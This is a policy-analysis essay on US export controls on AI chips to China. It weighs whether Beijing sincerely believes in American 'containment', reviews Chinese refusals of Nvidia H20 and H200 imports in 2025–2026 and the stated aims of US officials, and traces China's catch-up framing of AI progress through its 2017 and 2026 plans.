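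Experiments partly avoid self-censorship because they compare randomly chosen groups that are under the same pressure. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three such experiments in China, which found that American protectionism lowered support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had similar results. Part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States specifically. These experiments are the closest evidence on how ordinary people respond to export controls, but they measure what people want China to do, not what they think Washington intends.

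American policy may affect Chinese opinion less than these results suggest. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation and finds that it reflects factors inside China more than pressure from outside. If so, lifting the controls might do little to change the views of the most suspicious.

Popular anger can also be useful to the government. According to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often tells foreigners that nationalism at home limits its room for compromise, although the party has extensive means of controlling public opinion. A poll showing widespread belief in containment supports Beijing's argument whether or not its leaders share that belief.

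### The chips Beijing could have bought

Turning down a scarce and valuable product requires a sacrifice that answering a survey does not. China had protested since 2022 that Washington was withholding advanced chips. In 2025 Washington began to offer some of them, which tested whether Beijing wanted only access.

At first Beijing seemed eager for a larger Nvidia presence in China. Fortune reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng told Jensen Huang in April 2025 that China would welcome one, soon after the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip. On 14 July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to license the chip again. The newsletter ARPU describes a trade in which China agreed to resume exports of some rare earth minerals.

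The next day Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, explained the decision on CNBC. He said Washington was not selling China "our best stuff, not our second-best stuff, not even our third-best", according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Quartz reports that he also said China could build its own chips, so the United States wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" and keep China buying. He said it aimed to sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

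In China, talk of addiction to a foreign product recalls opium. British merchants sold the drug there in the nineteenth century, and Chinese schoolbooks date a "century of humiliation" from the first of the two wars that followed. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". The internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry then pressed companies harder to avoid the H20 and buy domestic chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

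The account of the insult rests on that one newspaper report, which other outlets repeated. The account also explains only part of the policy, because Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. But Lutnick had publicly described a strategy for keeping the American lead that depended on China continuing to buy American chips, so officials who already argued for refusing them could now quote the American commerce secretary in support.

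In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). By May 2026 Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But in mid-June Beijing had not yet allowed any imports, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). A month later Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

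Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. In July the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running finished models.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that these chips were to remain in Hong Kong, which could not supply the power to run them.

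AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On the mainland, a server with eight H200s was on offer for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. At the older price, 600,000 chips would be worth around $20 billion. The count comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of this generation of chips for the quarter to 25 October, so the count may be too high or include chips Nvidia had not yet booked as sold. Even a much smaller stockpile would mean Beijing was keeping out chips that Chinese companies badly wanted.

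Beijing was more open to a weaker product. In September the industry ministry asked companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards they planned to buy and signalled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). In October, Stan's *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth $35 billion, but that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders.

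Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed H200s and related products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier over an affair with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence. He returned after 11 days, at Trump's request, and defended chip sales to China before Congress on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He did not announce that shipments had resumed.

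White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if Washington confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Low deliveries since mid-November are therefore no longer good evidence of what Beijing wants, and the preceding eleven months are more informative.

### Why hold back?

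Fear of dependence fits the record well. Bresnick argues that Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips again, whatever it allows now. China therefore buys some American chips while it builds its own industry. Fear of dependence would also explain why officials treated training and inference differently. China keeps a model trained on American chips even if the supply stops, but a service used by hundreds of millions of people needs more chips as it grows.

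Beijing might have limited the H200 to protect domestic chipmakers or pursue self-reliance, even if it thought American intentions were harmless. It has told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Bresnick. *China Trends 24*, from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, describes self-reliance as a long-term goal that Chinese planners pursue without much concern for whether Washington can slow them down.

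Protection alone is a less convincing explanation for 2026, when chips were scarce. Huawei was reportedly going to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips that year, and it would probably have found buyers for most of them even with more H200s on the market. The longer-term benefit of protection is in software, because developers who write for Nvidia's chips are slow to move to others. Huawei therefore needs them to start using its products before Nvidia's become plentiful again. Lutnick hoped to create this same dependence on Nvidia's chips, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

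Beijing may also have refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic, hoping to be offered a better chip. Keeping Nvidia out gave the company a reason to lobby Washington. A better chip, the H200, did arrive within months, but Beijing limited that too. If it was bargaining, then, it wanted a still more advanced chip or a wider concession.

Officials publicly cited security when they warned companies off the H20, though ARPU calls the stated concerns vague. The worry had some basis, because American legislators had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. The January rule on the H200 added to the grounds for suspicion by requiring every chip to pass through an American laboratory before export. But the companies Beijing allowed to buy the chips were China's most important AI companies, and a serious fear of hidden controls would have been a reason to keep the chips away from them.

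The companies' huge orders make it harder to judge whether the belief is sincere. They might mean that the companies don't share the government's fears, but a company that expects Washington to cut off supplies also has good reason to buy as much as possible beforehand. The same expectation can lead companies to stockpile and the government to restrict imports.

### Leaders, officials and the public

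The import limits justify high confidence that China's leaders expect Washington to restrict chips again and are willing to make sacrifices to reduce their exposure to such restrictions. They kept the limits through much of 2026, while Xi and Trump spoke of "strategic stability" and Xi's public statements had become mild. If the distrust had been only a negotiating position, that would have been the time to drop it and accept the chips.

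Chinese leaders fear dependence on American technology, but it is less certain that they believe Washington's purpose is to stop China's rise. To fear dependence, they need only believe that the United States can cut off supplies and might do so, for whatever reason. European governments also worry about dependence, but they do not accuse Washington of containing them. Xi's accusations of containment in 2023 make it more likely than not that he believes some version of the claim. There is little evidence that he privately accepts the strongest version, in which Washington's military worries play no part.

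Officials below the top leadership are harder to judge because repeating the government's position is part of their job. A 2013 Carnegie Endowment survey, one of the few to include Chinese elites, found that most of them saw the United States as a competitor and only a small minority saw it as an enemy. That was nine years before the chip controls, and opinion has probably hardened since. The reported anger at Lutnick suggests real resentment, while the industry ministry's survey of companies' buying plans suggests that officials were weighing costs case by case. Most of these officials probably distrust American intentions, but any estimate of how many believe in a deliberate plan to contain China deserves low confidence.

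The evidence supports fairly high confidence that most Chinese people believe in containment in a general sense. Even if a quarter of respondents in the 2025 Tsinghua survey had hidden a different opinion, more than half would still have meant what they said. The overrepresentation of graduates probably matters less than it seems, because The Carter Center found that more educated people were only slightly more likely to see America as a threat. But none of these surveys included a question about why Washington restricts chips, so they cannot show how many Chinese people would accept military security as part of the reason.

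## Is the containment reading correct?

Chinese leaders and citizens can sincerely believe that the United States is containing China and still be mistaken. The evidence contradicts Xi's strongest version of the claim, that the technology restrictions are "nothing but" a move to hold China back. Military worries helped shape the rules, and Washington has offered China things it would have withheld under a policy of general obstruction. The evidence for a narrower version is much better. American officials set out to slow China's progress in advanced AI and impair its chip industry, and they said so in writing. They also gave a military reason, which Beijing omits from its accusation.

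### Why a ban does not reveal its purpose

Suppose a government wants to keep advanced technology from a rival's army but does not mind how well the rival's hospitals and shops do. This is easy with torpedoes, which only navies want, but hard with AI chips, because the same chip can train a translation model or a model that picks out targets, and the seller cannot tell from the order which it will be used for. A civilian buyer can also resell the chip, rent out time on it or hand over the finished model. The government can sell to everyone and accept that the army will benefit, or refuse everyone and hurt civilian buyers too. If it fears the army more than it values the sales, it will refuse everyone.

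A second government, which wants to stop the rival's development as such, will also refuse everyone, so an observer sees the same ban in both cases. Probability theory explains why the ban settles so little. Let D stand for development-blocking and M for military denial. After the ban, the observer's odds should be:

P(D | ban) / P(M | ban) = [P(ban | D) / P(ban | M)] × [P(D) / P(M)]

The fraction in the first square brackets measures how much more likely the ban is under D than under M. When civilian and military uses look alike, both governments would impose the ban, so that fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Someone in Beijing who already suspected containment and someone in Washington who trusted the military explanation will therefore both keep their views, without either of them reasoning badly.

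Scholars of international relations call the missing property distinguishability. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. Foreigners have less reason to believe that a civilian buyer will remain civilian where private companies answer to the state and where civilian and military industry are closely mixed.

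### How Washington stopped telling buyers apart

After China entered the Korean War in 1950, Washington imposed a total embargo, harsher than the one on the Soviet Union, and kept it until 1971. According to Kot, the embargo aimed both to weaken China's army and to delay the country's modernisation, on the assumption that any civilian gain would eventually help the military. The present controls fall well short of that deliberate effort to block China's development.

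In the 1980s the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. It sold China torpedoes, radar for locating artillery and equipment for making shells. It was willing to supply both civilian and military buyers, so it didn't need to separate them.

The United States stopped selling arms to China in 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, and the Soviet collapse then removed the two countries' common enemy. But American companies still wanted to sell computers to China, and European and Japanese rivals would have taken any business they gave up. Washington therefore set different rules for civilian and military buyers. From 1996 a Chinese civilian could import a computer capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations a second without a licence, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million. A 2007 rule made it explicit policy to approve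 exports for civilian use and generally refuse those that would directly and significantly help China's armed forces. In 2020, about 98% of the $22.6 billion in American exports to China involving controlled dual-use technology still went without a licence.

Kot attributes the end of this system largely to Xi, who tightened the party's hold on private business and promoted military-civil fusion. Washington at first responded by adding more companies to the Entity List. The number of Chinese names on the list grew almost sixfold between May 2019 and March 2025, and BIS justified about two-thirds of the additions by military use in China. In October 2022 Washington went further and restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country. Kot quotes two export control specialists, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who concluded that the US government now saw China's ability to make such chips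 as a danger, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

This history makes the military explanation credible, because American officials struggled with the problem for decades before AI became important. But it doesn't prove that the problem caused the controls. Kot concedes that a general fear of China could have produced both the new restrictions and the belief that Chinese companies are indistinguishable from the army. The cleanest test would compare two equally hostile periods, one in which buyers were easier to tell apart than in the other, but Kot doubts that such a pair exists. The Entity List count has a similar weakness, since it records the reasons BIS gave and not what the companies did. Western governments have also put tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have little military use, so part of the rivalry is economic.

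### The American case about the armed forces

The American argument begins with Chinese policy and does not require proof that a particular company has supplied chips to the military. China's 2017 national AI plan made military-civil fusion a core mission and called for technology to flow both ways between the military and civilian sectors. Officials have since adopted a broader phrase, an "integrated national strategic system". Companies have limited means of refusing state demands. For example, the state holds a "golden share", a small stake with special rights, in a ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board.

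The Chinese military also buys AI from private companies. Kot reports a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington of 343 AI contracts that the military published in 2020, covering areas including autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare and automated target recognition. Private technology companies made up 60.8% of the 273 known suppliers, outnumbering the state-owned firms that had traditionally armed the country. Civilian companies find it easier to buy foreign components, so the military can get around restrictions on itself by buying from these companies.

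Most importantly, inspecting chips would not keep their benefits from the military, because an AI model is a file that can be copied. Even if an inspector could confirm that every Nvidia chip in a civilian data centre stayed there, the army could use a model trained on those chips without touching them. If the company published the model for download, the army could get it without the company's help. A government that believed advanced models would soon matter in war would therefore have good reason to limit the training itself.

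The evidence has gaps. Most of the suppliers in the procurement study were small, specialised firms with less than $1 million in registered capital, unlike the laboratories that train the largest models. According to official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military work in 2016. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai from its list of Chinese military companies after they challenged their listings, though some analysts thought it did so to avoid revealing intelligence in court.

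Triolo, a technology consultant, is more sceptical in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, written in early 2026. He found no evidence that DeepSeek worked directly for the Chinese government or that advanced generative models had given any army a decisive new capability. He added that every army tries to exploit civilian technology, and that American AI companies work openly with the Pentagon. These are good reasons to doubt that the danger was already present. They are weaker objections to a precaution, because a government has to take one before a rival's army gains a decisive capability.

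Keeping the technology from China's military was therefore probably a real aim of the controls. That aim can also explain much of their breadth, which Chinese officials treat as proof of bad faith.

### What American officials said they were doing

The most useful statement of intent came in December 2024, when the Biden administration restricted fast memory and more chipmaking tools. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two main objectives: "slowing the PRC's development of advanced AI" that could change warfare, and "impairing the PRC's development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". In the same press release, the head of export enforcement said the new Entity List entries were meant "to stop PRC companies from leveraging U.S. technology to indigenously produce advanced semiconductors". Alan Estevez,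 who ran BIS, also said there that the United States had to "stay ahead of the PRC".

One document thus contains all three aims: military denial in its justification, keeping the lead in Estevez's summary, and blocking development within a single industry in its second objective. Chinese officials rarely quote it, although it is much better evidence of purpose than a campaign slogan.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had been just as direct a year earlier. She warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to fall below the limit in a way that "enables them to do AI", she would "control it the very next day", as CSIS records. Her test was whether the chip was good for AI. She was speaking at a defence forum and probably had military AI in mind, but the chips she controlled also served Chinese internet companies.

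American officials also denied any wider purpose. In November 2022 Raimondo said the measures were aimed at China's military capacity and that Washington was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said in April 2023 that they were not designed "to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation". Kot quotes both. Yellen's denial is believable for the Chinese economy as a whole, but hard to reconcile with the later aim of impairing the country's chip industry, since making advanced chips is part of technological modernisation.

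Slowing China's civilian laboratories is part of how the controls are supposed to work, not a by-product as the denials suggest. If those laboratories had matched the best American models despite the rules, the policy would have failed by BIS's own reasoning, because the army could then have used their models. Beijing is therefore right that the controls involve holding back civilian AI, even if the policy's supporters sincerely want only to deny advanced AI to China's army.

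### What the rules allow

The details of the rules are better evidence of Washington's aim than a ban alone, especially where Washington permitted something that one of the possible aims would have led it to forbid. The table compares some of the rules' main features with each aim.

| Feature of the rules | Military denial | Lead-keeping | Development-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences depend on where a company has its headquarters | Fits, if buyers cannot be told apart | Fits | Fits |
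| Controls on tools and software for making advanced chips | Fits, if any Chinese capacity is a danger | Fits | Fits, for one industry |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits poorly |
| Sales to China limited to half of American sales | Little connection | Fits well | Fits poorly |
| Exemption for recommender systems | Fits well | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Continued trade in older chips and most other goods | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

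The headquarters test is the bluntest of these features because the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it regardless of what a company does with the chips. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing from it about the aim of the controls.

The H200 rule is much more revealing. To sell the chip in China, an exporter must show that the sale does not break the separate bans on military users, and the buyer must screen its own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wants the names of remote users in China and several other countries. These checks resemble the sorting of buyers that Washington had supposedly given up as impossible. If they work, the case for refusing every Chinese buyer is weaker than officials had claimed. If they do not, Washington agreed to sell powerful chips knowing that some of the benefit would reach the Chinese army. Either way, military denial did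 not decide the matter. Washington seems to have judged that China could have the H200 and still stay behind, and that American companies would gain some money and influence from the sales.

Beijing kept most of these chips out, but the American offer is still evidence against the containment reading, because a government determined to stop Chinese AI would not have made it.

The widening of the controls supports the containment reading, though less than it first appears to. The 2022 rules set the threshold for advanced processors at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations of manufacturing, when the leading factories had already reached 7 and 5. Triolo argues that officials never properly defined "advanced", so the "small yard" of restricted technology kept growing as the technology progressed. If he is right, some of the expansion came from poor drafting rather than a plan.

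Other additions were more deliberate. The controls now cover the memory, design software and manufacturing equipment that China would need to replace American chips with its own. The November 2026 rule, best known for limiting remote access, also gave foundries fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the AI controls when BIS has not approved its designer, according to Morrison Foerster. These additions make sense if Washington wants a lead that China cannot close by its own efforts, and are difficult to explain if it only wants to stay ahead.

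At least one expansion of US export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, failed. Kot called it the clearest sign of an American ambition to stem the flow of AI technology to China, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS never enforced it and had issued no replacement by June 2026. The remote access rule has since restored part of the Diffusion Rule.

### A government that disagrees with itself

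American officials and experts have argued over nearly every step, though those who allege containment treat Washington as having a single purpose. According to the Asia Society, supporters of looser controls, like Lutnick, want to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, and they also say the chips on offer are a generation or more old. Tang and Tran (2026) objected in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up their shortage of computing power and train frontier models. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several bills to tighten the controls while the administration was trying to sell chips.

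The executive branch was divided too. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the November rule, its press release described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The wording suggests that the bureau did not want the rule, or at least did not want to be credited with it.

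These quarrels are strong evidence against a settled plan to stop China's development. They are much weaker evidence against an American effort to stay ahead, because both camps usually claim that their policy will achieve this. Supporters of sales hope to make China dependent on American technology, while supporters of restrictions hope to slow it down. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes the proposed legislation as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and give American development more time, and predicts that export controls alone will largely fail.

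Some American analysts put the aim more starkly than officials do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes controls and domestic investment as a paired strategy to "push China back as far as possible". It assumes that planners expect lasting dominance for the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. For an official who believed that, keeping a lead and stopping the rival would be nearly the same goal. But according to Triolo, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, has said that the controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance. Wolf left the government in 2017, so he did not write the rules at issue.

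### Where the gap stands

Chinese AI models remain behind American ones, but not by much. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". The 2.7% gap in the Stanford AI Index is compatible with that lag, since leading models can have similar scores even when one company reached its score much earlier. The strongest public models at the end of the year were still American. If AI has been advancing faster since the summer, as Amodei wrote in September, the same lag in months now means a larger difference in ability.

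The gap in computing capacity is far wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

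National totals are less certain. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The Chinese figure left out smuggled chips but included 1.9 million reduced-performance Nvidia chips, whose delivery both governments then obstructed. CSIS also argued that the total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. It thought China could do that for now, but would struggle once training a leading model took millions of chips.

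### How much of the gap did the controls cause?

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and for chipmaking we have a fairly good basis for the comparison. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and which only ASML makes. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC.

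That counterfactual is a guess, and it assumes SMIC would have mastered a very difficult machine. But the scale of the shortage supports the general point. Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had reportedly imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips the year before. Huawei had also obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company.

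The comparison is harder for AI models because American companies have much more money as well as more chips. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Some of the computing gap would therefore exist without any controls. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek also had to limit access to its service after its R1 model became popular, presumably because it had too few chips. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality but might have made it harder to serve many users.

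Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term. Chinese laboratories made up some of the difference with more efficient designs, smuggled chips, rented computing abroad and distillation of American models. Chan argues that the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking over a longer period. Domestic chips took 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Chinese suppliers are replacing Nvidia, but a company can gain market share quickly when the law keeps its best competitor out. China had also set a goal in 2014, long before the controls, of leading the chip industry by 2030.

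Jin and colleagues found more copying of open AI projects in China around American policy events, but their study has the same comparison problem. They tracked GitHub activity around three rounds of export controls and the signing of the CHIPS Act, an American subsidy law that was not mainly a restriction on China. They compared language-model projects with other software. They also compared activity they associated with China to activity they associated with the United States.

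GitHub does not reliably record where a developer lives, so the researchers inferred it from the time of day. They counted all activity up to the hour beginning at 17:00 as Chinese and everything later as American. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, and on that clock the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the American morning. Some of the apparent Chinese response may therefore have come from Europeans and Americans. The finding is suggestive, but it is a weak measure of what the controls did.

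### Why an effect does not prove an intent

If the controls did help Chinese open models spread, nobody in Washington wanted that result. Policies often have unintended effects, including some that defeat their purpose. Huawei's larger market share, for example, is no evidence that BIS intended to help Huawei.

The same caution applies to effects that hurt China. DeepSeek would be short of chips whether American officials wanted to weaken the Chinese army, keep a lead or stop China's progress, so its shortage is not evidence for one of these aims over the others. The success of Chinese models does not show that Washington never tried to hold them back, because it may have tried and failed. The American documents of 2024 are better evidence of intent than any benchmark. They show that Washington intended to slow China's advanced AI and impair its chipmaking, for reasons that BIS described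 as military, but not that it intended to keep China poor or stop its development in general. The trade that Washington still permits is good evidence against that broader aim.

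## By what standard does China judge its progress in AI?

Chinese officials and strategists have long judged their country's progress by how far it trails the leader, which in AI usually means the United States. This catch-up standard is much older than the chip controls, and it is clearest in Chinese plans for science and industry and in Chinese writing about war. For the everyday use of AI, Beijing instead judges progress by how much of China's own economy and society adopts the technology. This difference is relevant to the common American claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

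### "The backward get beaten"

The official account of modern Chinese history begins with a defeat by a country with better technology. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain used steamers and guns to overcome a much larger empire, and over the following decades foreign powers took ports, territory and indemnities from China. In that account, the "century of humiliation" ended only with the Communist Party's victory in 1949.

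The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and about a twentieth in 1950. China's total output was slightly higher in 1950 than in 1820, but its population had grown much faster, so the average person was poorer. China's share of world output fell because other countries had industrialised and grown in the meantime.

Chinese schoolchildren learn the saying 落后就要挨打 (*luohou jiu yao aida*), "the backward get beaten". It echoes a 1931 speech in which Stalin told Soviet factory managers that those who fall behind get beaten, and that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up. Mao wrote in 1963 that China would be beaten unless it overcame its economic and technical backwardness within a few decades. Xi used the saying in 2015, but added that the party had largely solved the problem of being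 beaten and now had to deal with being scolded. He still warned in a speech to business leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that closing doors "leaves one behind".

A related belief is that China missed the earlier industrial revolutions. In the usual telling, the Qing dynasty ignored steam power, war and disorder kept China from making much use of electricity and mass production, and the country adopted computers late. Officials place AI in the next "round" of technological revolution. Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI development was a strategic question because it would help decide whether China could seize this round's opportunities. On this view, a late start can set a country back for generations, so delay looks more dangerous than a failed investment.

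Judging progress by this standard has also badly misled China. In November 1957, after Nikita Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States within fifteen years, Mao promised that China would overtake Britain in steel. During the Great Leap Forward that followed, officials tried to surpass Britain's steel output without acquiring a comparable industry. Villagers melted down tools in backyard furnaces to meet steel quotas, and much of the metal was useless. The campaign helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

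It is hard to say how much of China's AI policy comes from these memories. Governments of late-industrialising countries commonly measure themselves against the leader, as Japan's did in the nineteenth century, and a Chinese government with no memory of humiliation would probably still want better chips. The party has also cultivated the memory, expanding "patriotic education" after the protests of 1989 partly because, in this story, the party ended the humiliation. The history adds to the ordinary wish to catch up a conviction that a country which lags is in danger.

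### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by specialists in Chinese technology policy, shows how far the Council used other countries as its reference point. The Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that the major developed countries were already treating it as a national strategy.

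The Council said that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but that there was "still a gap" with the developed countries. It said China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and had far too few leading specialists. The Council wanted the country to seize a "major historic opportunity", and it set targets for three dates.

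| Year | China's standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications at "a world-leading level" | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at "world-leading levels" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

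Auditors could check the industrial targets if there were an agreed definition of the industry. The targets for China's standing are much harder to check, because the Council did not define "world-leading" and because meeting them depends on what other countries do. Chinese laboratories could improve every year and still miss these targets if American laboratories improved faster.

English translations of the final target also differ. In DigiChina's translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà): Artificial intelligence plan* (2017), a summary for language learners, has "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally". The Chinese adjective, 主要 (*zhuyao*), can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to show which is meant. DigiChina's wording suggests that China wants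 to come first, while China Daily's would let it share the top rank.

The rest of the plan favours the more ambitious reading. The Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and hoped that China would occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology by 2030. In China Daily's wording, the 2020 target was to "catch up with the world's leading level", and this was only the first of three steps. Americans who read the plan as a bid for leadership had good grounds. But the targets concern the level China should reach, and none of them involves holding back another country.

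### The plan for 2026 to 2030

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, was China's first five-year plan since Washington imposed sweeping chip controls. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a full translation by a project on Chinese legal reform, gives the main objective for technology as "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". Chinese officials often sort technologies by whether China is running behind, alongside or in front (跟跑、并跑、领跑), and the objective is to move more of them into the second and third groups. Co-leading allows for an equal, which the White House's "unchallenged" dominance rules out. Governments can publish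 modest goals and hold larger ones, however, and in the opening chapter the planners are more combative, wanting China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition".

The planners want to close the gap through self-reliance. They promise "unconventional measures" for decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other technologies where China is weak. In AI, they want high-performance chips, dependable software to run on them, and a set of hardware and software that China controls. They also plan to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and they encourage companies to rent computing power so existing chips do not sit idle.

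Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, argued in DigiChina's forum that Beijing now aims to strengthen everything around the chip, as well as to catch up in one generation of chip manufacturing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China attributed the emphasis on efficiency to the controls. The state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, Schaefer wrote, but it can stop local governments from building data centres that nobody needs. Even this domestic problem was measured against the United States. To illustrate the waste, Schaefer cited figures from a state-backed Chinese think tank, which put the use of cloud computing at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States.

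China wanted self-reliance before the United States imposed its controls. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes a party that has traditionally seen science through the lens of national security and has long promoted home-grown technology. American policy then made self-reliance a necessity. At the annual political meetings in 2024, the computer scientist Zhang Yunquan complained that too many companies were spreading scarce computing power over too many models. He wanted the state to form teams like those of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Unlike the failed steel campaign, that programme is the best-loved example of catching up. Zhang was only one delegate, but the new plan promises to improve the "whole-of-nation system", under which the state directs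 companies, universities and laboratories towards a common technical goal.

None of the plan's 20 headline indicators compares China with another country. They include growth in research spending of more than 7% a year and a rise in the core digital industries from 10.5% to 12.5% of the economy. The comparisons are in the surrounding prose and in the longer-term goals, such as reaching the income per person of "moderately developed countries" by 2035. The catch-up standard sets the country's long-term goal, but most of the numbers officials have to report are domestic.

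### The American example in Chinese military writing

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, provides the most systematic evidence on the catch-up standard in AI. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the country's largest academic database, whose titles contained both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事). The articles total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of their authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics at military institutes, universities and companies. The study combines a reading of each article with word counts from a Chinese text-analysis program.

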